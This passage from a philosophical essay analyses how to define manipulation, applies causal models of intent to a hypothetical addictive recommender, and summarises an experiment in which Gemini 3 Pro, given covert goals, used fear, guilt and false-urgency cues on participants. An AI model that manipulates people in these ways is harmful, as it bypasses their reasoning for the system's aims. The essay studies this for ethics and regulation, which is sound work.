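A bigger difficulty is that Foxabbott and colleagues' framework can't represent a user who is both hooked and unaware. They predict behaviour by working up from the lowest level of beliefs and letting each player choose what is best according to its own beliefs. A hooked user, who watches against their own interest, doesn't behave like this. The modeller may instead fix the user's policy in advance, but the user then becomes part of the environment and has no beliefs.

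We could avoid this problem by splitting the user's behaviour into two stages. The user first decides whether to open the app, and a fixed rule then determines whether they keep watching. Suppose a session is worth 1 to the user if the app is helpful and −1 if it is addictive, and staying away is worth 0. If the app is addictive, users who are sure it is helpful will open it, but would have stayed away had they known the truth.

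However, these users do have a false belief about the app. In this approach, hidden influence always involves some misplaced confidence about S, because T's probabilities have to add up to 1. A person who has never thought of the true game must therefore put all of their probability on false ones. The model can't distinguish a Tonya who has never wondered about Irving's motives from one who is convinced that they are innocent. If Tonya has no false beliefs, she knows what Irving is doing and is frightened anyway.

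### A candidate definition

Tonya's case is a reason to leave covertness out of the definition. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also calls manipulation only "sometimes hidden". The faulty-state account seems the best starting point, since the other two accounts had to rely on a similar judgement to separate the hard cases. Combined with the test for intention, it suggests the following definition.

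In a setting $e$, S manipulates T through a state $M = m$ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. S intentionally causes $M = m$, where $M$ describes T's state of mind and lies on a path from S's decision to T's, and T would have decided differently had $M$ taken a value that fits T's situation;
3. $m$ does not fit T's situation in $e$;
4. S does not believe that $m$ fits.

The fourth condition uses belief in the formal sense. Irving would send the reports whether he observed that flying was dangerous or that it was safe, so he doesn't believe that the fear fits. This condition plays the same role as the requirement, in the definition of deception, that S must not believe the false proposition. If $M$ is T's confidence in a proposition, and high confidence fits only if the proposition is true, we get a version of deception in which S must intend the false belief as well as the decision.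 That version gives the right answer for the man who ordered someone out of the room and never thought about a fire.

| Case | Means | Does it fit? | Does S believe that it fits? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving would send the reports whatever the risk | fear | no | no | yes |
| Irving would stop if he saw that flying was safe | fear | no | yes | no |
| Campaigners against smoking show graphic pictures | fear | yes | yes | no |
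| Addictive recommender | craving | no | no | yes |
| Helpful recommender | interest | yes | makes no difference | no |

The definition doesn't cover everything that people call manipulation. The encyclopedia retells Joel Rudinow's case of a man who pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man manipulates the officer by giving him a false belief. He seems to manipulate the psychiatrist too, but she has no faulty state of mind, so the definition doesn't count this as manipulation. We could either add a clause for people who exploit rules in this way or follow philosophers such as Claudia Mills, who reserves the word for influence on the target's inner states.

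The third condition is the weakest, because the modeller has to supply the standard when $M$ is a fear or a craving. When $M$ is a belief, the game already contains the standard, since each setting determines whether the proposition believed is true.

T's utility can't determine whether a state fits, because some manipulation benefits its target. A definition based on utility would say that a state fits if it doesn't lead T to a worse choice. This uses only what is already in the game, and it gives plausible results in some cases. The fear lowers Tonya's utility by 99.9 and the craving lowers the user's by 1, while a smoker who quits out of fear is probably better off. The definition also resembles a proposal by Anne Barnhill, who adds to Noggle's norms that the influence is typically not in the target's self-interest. But in another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has left an abusive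 partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may be right to do it, but it would still have been better to find another way. If a state fits whenever it improves the choice, Irving hasn't manipulated Tonya, even if the fear he used was groundless.

Utility is also an unreliable standard if the influence changes it. Once resisting the craving lowers the user's utility by 2, watching becomes the better choice. A modeller who measured the user's utility after a month on the app might therefore conclude that the craving did no harm, while one who measured it on the first day would conclude that it did. The game doesn't specify which measurement to use.

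The philosopher Shlomo Cohen instead gives up on exact conditions. He argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no set of features that is both necessary and sufficient. Influences are more or less manipulative depending on features such as how far they exploit someone's vulnerabilities and how transparent they are. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an issue for September 2026 in which he and Noggle debate the question. If Cohen is right, the last column of the table should contain degrees instead of yes or no.

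The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but argues that the law needs only an approximate one that picks out the forms worth regulating. A regulator could apply the third condition this way by listing the states that a platform may not use as a means, such as compulsive craving, without first settling what makes a state faulty. An auditor would then only have to show that the platform's system intends to cause one of them.

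## Whether a manipulator must intend anything

It's harder to prove that a platform's system intends to cause craving than that it does cause it. If manipulation doesn't require the intention, an auditor doesn't have to prove it. When Irving frightens Tonya out of flying, he may intend three things: that she stay at home, that she be afraid, and that she be more afraid than the facts warrant. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts the first intention as a requirement, at least for human manipulators, but they disagree about the other two.

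The best argument for requiring intention comes from pairs of cases that differ only in what someone intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one such case to reject the excuse that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable anyway. Jones and a rival candidate are riding to a job interview in a packed subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but Jones deliberately bumps his rival out of the door just as it closes. The example also shows why intention seems to matter, because an accidental bump would have made the rival just as late, but we wouldn't accuse Jones of scheming.

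Many definitions therefore include intention. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says that, on the dominant view, manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities. Gorin disputes the part about rationality. Leturc and Bonnet, in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, include the requirement in a formal logic, where a manipulator deliberately uses the victim as an instrument and takes care to conceal this.

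### An aim pursued without care

The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough: the manipulator aims to get someone to do what she wants and is reckless about how she gets it. The manipulator needn't be aware of this aim.

Kate Manne supports a similar conclusion with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Manne takes the presents to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If that is right, people can manipulate without consciously intending to produce the state they produce. Someone who thinks manipulation requires such an intention can deny that the presents are manipulative. But according to the encyclopedia, young children also sometimes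 seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions, and it would be odd for a theory to rule this out.

The counterfactual test also makes it possible to accept both premises and deny that Joan's intention has to be conscious. Suppose she gains 10 from her relatives' attention and loses 4 by giving them presents. The presents make them feel guilty, and only guilt makes them attentive. Giving is then worth 6 and not giving is worth 0, so she gives. If the relatives were going to feel guilty anyway, not giving would be worth 10, so she would not give. By this test she therefore intends the guilt, whether or not she would admit it to herself. Her case is a problem only for definitions that require intention to be conscious.

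Recklessness is a bigger problem for the test. A salesman might say whatever closes the sale and never consider whether he is frightening his customers. He intends the sale, but if his model of the situation has no variable for fear, he doesn't intend the fear. He doesn't foresee it as virtually certain either, so it isn't obliquely intended. Baron would still count him as a manipulator.

Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. In a later post in *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this carelessness "indifference", because the older word suggested laziness and manipulators can be painstaking schemers.

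The fullest argument for this view comes from Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Its target is Noggle's 1996 proposal that manipulators try to make people violate norms of thought and feeling. The first premise is that some manipulators try to do nothing of the kind:

- Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat what he has made or he will hurt himself.
- The manager of a school cafeteria puts healthy food where students are most likely to take it.
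- A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, and wins office.

Mark wants the food eaten, the manager wants healthier students, and the politician wants votes. Any errors in people's thinking are side effects, and the politician's voters make no such errors. The second premise is that we could save the 1996 proposal only by adding norms for the manipulator, such as a norm of honest intentions, and that these would explain all the cases without the original norms. Klenk concludes that manipulation violates a norm about how to choose one's means of influence.

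This is a good argument against requiring the manipulator to intend that the target's state be faulty, but the manipulator may still have to intend the state itself. Mark's threat works by alarming Carola, and he would have no use for it if she were already alarmed enough to eat. The candidate definition in the previous section avoids the objection because it requires S to intend the fear or the craving, with a separate condition for whether that state fits the situation.

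Klenk also offers a counterfactual version of indifference. The manipulator chose a method and would have chosen it even if it hadn't revealed any reasons to the target. Klenk applies this to the meditation app Headspace, asking whether its designers would have sent the same push notifications if these hadn't shown users any reason to be mindful. On the definition, "yes" should mean manipulation, since the designers would have been after engagement regardless. (The paper has "no" at this point, which looks like a slip.)

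Taken literally, this version also covers a well-meaning teacher whose explanation only confuses her pupil, because she chose an explanation that revealed no reasons. We can exclude her by asking what she would have done if she had known it would confuse him. She would have tried another explanation, whereas the politician would have used her arguments whether or not they revealed any reasons, as long as they won votes.

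Once we add "had she known", Klenk's condition closely resembles the fourth condition of the candidate definition, that S doesn't believe that the target's state fits. Both conditions hold if the influencer would have acted the same way regardless. The two accounts still differ on whether the influence has to leave the target in a faulty state. The candidate definition requires this, so it doesn't count the politician as a manipulator, because her voters end up with well-founded beliefs, whereas Klenk's account does.

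That makes Klenk's category very large. Klenk accepts that it includes much ordinary selling and often the way parents treat small children, but replies that manipulation in this sense needn't be wrong. It may also include most machines, since Klenk suggests that they can't represent one thing as a reason for another and so can't aim to reveal reasons. But if every recommender manipulates, the concept no longer helps us choose between recommenders. The helpful one shows dramas to people who like them because those people watch dramas. It would show them anything else they watched as reliably, and in this respect it is like the politician.

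### When helping costs more

Klenk suggests that causal models could test for negligence and calls for a concrete model. The recommender example can serve as that model with one change. Neither Klenk nor Ward and colleagues propose the analysis that follows.

Suppose that matching content to a user's taste lowers the system's utility by 0.1, perhaps because of the computation it takes, while addictive content and "always comedy" don't lower it at all. We add a variable $C$ for this reduction, so that the system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not, minus $C$. The addictive policy still yields 1, but the helpful policy now yields 0.9, so the two no longer tie.

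| Alternative to the addictive policy | What we guarantee | Value of the alternative | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | nothing | 0.9 | no |
| Helpful | everyone watches | 0.9 | no |
| Helpful | everyone feels a craving | 0.9 | no |
| Helpful | no cost for drama fans | 0.95 | no |
| Helpful | no cost for anyone | 1 | yes |
| Always comedy | nothing | 0.5 | no |
| Always comedy | drama fans watch | 1 | yes |
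| Always comedy | drama fans feel a craving | 1 | yes |

When the alternative is the helpful policy, guaranteeing that users watch makes no difference, because they would have watched anyway. Helping users becomes as good as hooking them only if the cost of helping is removed, so the system hooks them to avoid that cost. The system still intends both the watching and the craving when the alternative is "always comedy".

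This supports half of what Klenk says. A system can prefer manipulation to honest help without having the goal of harming its users, and the outcome that explains the preference needn't involve their minds. But the comparison with "always comedy" shows that the craving isn't a mere side effect of the system's policy.

If helping is free, the two policies tie again, and no outcome explains why the system hooks users when it could have helped them.

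We can represent indifference by letting $w$ be the value the system places on its users' having a good reason to watch. The helpful policy then earns $0.9 + w$ and the addictive policy still earns 1, so the system chooses the helpful policy if $w$ is more than 0.1. A system with $w = 0$ is indifferent in Klenk's sense. One with $w = 0.05$ isn't indifferent, but it still chooses the addictive policy, because 0.95 is less than 1. Baron's word "reckless" suits it better, since it has some concern for how it influences people, but too little. Klenk's counterfactual condition also covers this system, because the system knowingly uses a method that reveals no reasons.

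If helping people doesn't reduce the rest of its utility, a system that maximises utility will help them if it has any positive concern for them, however small. So if it hooks them instead, $w$ can't be positive. This case gives the clearest evidence of indifference, even though no outcome explains the system's choice.

The definition of intention can't express indifference by itself, because it counts both means and ends as intended. The helpful recommender intends to interest its users, as the previous section showed, but may still have $w = 0$. The same models can express indifference, however, and an auditor could estimate $w$ by varying the penalty for helping. A system that abandons the helpful policy at any penalty, however small, doesn't value its users' reasons, and one that keeps to it until the penalty reaches 0.3 values them at about 0.3. This works only if the system responds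 to penalties roughly as a utility maximiser would and has no other reason to help, such as avoiding complaints.

### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues address the dispute by considering AI systems whose designers never meant them to manipulate anyone. They describe four axes that a definition of manipulation may include or leave out.

| Axis | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does influencing people raise the system's reward in training? | A system may not act on an incentive, or may manipulate without one |
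| Intent | Can we understand the system as planning how its behaviour serves an objective? | Nobody agrees on how to measure this or how much is enough |
| Covertness | How far are people unaware of the way the system is trying to change them? | They may be unaware of its decision procedure, its training or its existence |
| Harm | Does the influence leave people worse off? | The answer depends on values and on what we compare with |

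Applying an axis such as harm can take a lot of judgement, because we have to choose what to compare people with. If we compare them with how they were before, every change counts as harm, including what they learn from a news feed. It is more sensible to compare them with how they would have changed without the recommender, but that might mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the recommender, and it isn't obvious that we should measure harm against that outcome.

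Including intent in a definition of manipulation creates a practical problem, because developers can't easily reduce manipulation by targeting intent when there is no agreed measure or threshold for it. Carroll and colleagues also see a problem with leaving intent out, however. The strictest definition they consider that doesn't mention intent requires behaviour to be covert, harmful and something the system had an incentive to do. A system that tries random actions while it learns might meet all three conditions once by accident, and they find a definition that counts this as manipulation too lax.

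Whether the definition is too lax depends on its purpose. If a finding of manipulation brings punishment or moral blame, it should matter that the effect was accidental. If the finding triggers a duty to fix the system, this matters much less, because the user who got hooked during a week of random trials is as badly off as any other hooked user. Carroll and colleagues insist that talk of a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

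Intent isn't sufficient either. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation, even when it does no harm. Carroll and colleagues object that a system for ordering a student's maths exercises is supposed to influence what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't.

Kenton and colleagues (2021) leave intent out of their definition of manipulation by language agents. According to Carroll and colleagues, the definition instead requires that the human's response benefit the system, which Kenton and colleagues propose to determine from the system's objective function. Benefit is easier to establish than intention but is a poor substitute for it, because a recommender that hooks a user by accident benefits from the extra viewing as much as one that does so systematically. Some systems may also manipulate people even though their objective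 doesn't reward it.

### Imitation and chance

Language models are the main example. They first learn to predict text, including novels, arguments and sales letters in which people manipulate one another. Carroll and colleagues say that imitating such text is the simplest way manipulation could arise in a language model. They point out that we can't find the source of this manipulation by looking at the objective function alone, because the source is the data.

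Suppose a model has learned from letters asking for money. Three in ten of them make the reader feel guilty, and the model writes guilt-inducing letters at the same rate. Its training rewarded it for matching the text, and the reader's decision about a new letter does not affect that reward, so no path runs from the model's output through the reader's decision to the model's utility. The model therefore has no instrumental control incentive to make the reader pay and, by the theorem of Ward and colleagues, does not intend to, though the reader may feel just as guilty.

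The behavioural test can give a different result. A human who writes such letters stops once the money arrives. If the training text contains whole exchanges, a model that imitates them well will also stop. Its behaviour then changes when we guarantee the payment, so by the behavioural definition it intends the payment. We should therefore distinguish copying a manipulator's phrases from copying how a manipulator responds to events. Some researchers think that language models infer the hidden aims of the people whose text they learn from, though Carroll and colleagues describe this as contested.

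Later training can add an incentive. Developers often train models further on human ratings, and Carroll and colleagues argue that this rewards whatever wins the rater's approval, such as an authoritative tone that hides mistakes. A style that a model first picked up by imitation may then persist because raters approve of it.

Chance poses a harder problem for the counterfactual definition. Suppose a recommender follows the helpful policy 95% of the time and shows addictive content at random the other 5%, with no costs. Everyone watches, so it earns 1. We compare it with "always comedy", which earns 0.5 because drama fans leave. We can raise this to 1 by guaranteeing the interest of the drama fans who saw a drama and the craving of those who saw addictive content, but leaving out either group gives less than 1. The craving therefore belongs to a minimal set, so by this definition the system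 intentionally causes it in exactly the settings where a random draw chose the content.

This is the wrong result if we want to call such cases accidents. It arises because the random draw is part of the system's policy, so switching to "always comedy" removes the draw. If we instead model the draw as something that happens to the system, like a fault that replaces its choice one time in twenty, the same users see addictive content under "always comedy" too. Guaranteeing their craving then changes nothing, so the system doesn't intend the craving. The verdict on chance manipulation therefore depends on whether the modeller assigns the randomness to the agent or to its environment. For a learning system that experiments on purpose, assigning it to the agent seems more natural, even though the system then intends what Carroll and colleagues would call an accident.

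Some philosophers would exclude such cases from the start. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* first limits the field to non-accidental influence, then divides that into persuasion, coercion and other kinds.

In practice, chance and selection often work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out variations in a platform's content, notifications and layout, and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm could easily end up with elements that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The encyclopedia lists several possible responses. We could drop the requirement that a manipulator intend something, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also adopt Klenk's account, or blame a designer who took too little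 care to prevent the result.

The second option is weaker than it looks. If the purchases had been guaranteed under any layout, the algorithm would have had no basis for keeping one layout over another. So if we treat the whole process of trial and selection as the agent, it passes a version of the behavioural test. But the process has no representation of guilt or craving, so we can say that it intends the purchase but hardly that it intends the state that produces it. This is close to Baron's description of a manipulator, who has an aim but does not care about the means.

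### An experiment on 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of manipulation by a language model so far, measured what the model said and what happened to the people it talked to. Its nine studies, run at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

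Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for instance on a policy or on which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns. In the explicit steering condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit steering condition, they gave it a covert goal without asking for such tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of a bonus payment to donate to a campaign or try a supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

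Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's conduct by using another language model to search the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear and guilt and attacks on other groups were the most common.

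The effects on participants varied by topic:

| Topic | Compared with the cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both strengthened and reversed more beliefs, and led more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs; no difference otherwise |
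| Health | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs |

In the policy studies, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often under explicit steering but was not significantly more effective. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't reliably predict success, and that researchers should measure the two separately. Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of effect "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have changed their mind in response to a good argument in the same conversation.

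The researchers' definition of manipulation mentions deliberately bypassing people's capacity to reason, but neither of their measures tests for intent. The cue count measures what the model did, and the changes in belief and behaviour measure its effects on people. The researchers knew the model's aim only because they had supplied it.

Even so, the result under non-explicit steering is relevant to the dispute. The model had an aim but no instruction to manipulate, and 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue. Baron and Klenk would expect this from an agent that pursues an aim without enough care about the means. The model could also be imitating people, who often appeal to fear when they argue about politics. Researchers could check whether the cues serve the model's goal by having some participants announce early on that they have changed their minds and will sign the petition.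 If the cues disappeared once the goal was assured, they were probably serving it. To test for indifference, researchers could give the model strong honest arguments for its side and see whether it still used the cues.

### Objective or effect

Legislators have had to decide whether to require intent without waiting for such tests. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

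Because an effect is enough, nobody has to prove that a company or its system aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. But the description of the technique includes the word "purposefully", which raises the question of intent again. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which already contained both this word and the choice between objective and effect. They read "purposefully" as requiring the AI system to have intent. Following Carroll and colleagues, they count a system as having intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves an objective, whatever computation it performs internally.

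On this reading, the addictive recommender uses a purposefully manipulative technique because it uses the craving to keep drama fans, and the harm to them need only be an effect. The model that copies guilt-inducing phrases without regard to the reader doesn't use such a technique, however much harm it does. The ban might still apply to it if its technique were subliminal or deceptive. A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due, for example, to age or economic situation. That clause also requires only an objective or an effect, and it omits the word "purposefully".

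The AI Act's requirement of significant harm may exclude more cases than the question of intent does. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes a chatbot that reinforces someone's low mood over months of conversations, none of which seems important by itself. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts that it will prevent such harm. Researchers also cannot test directly for significant harm before a system's release, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues give this as one reason for measuring smaller effects, such as a donation.

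Other areas of law differ on whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as key evidence.
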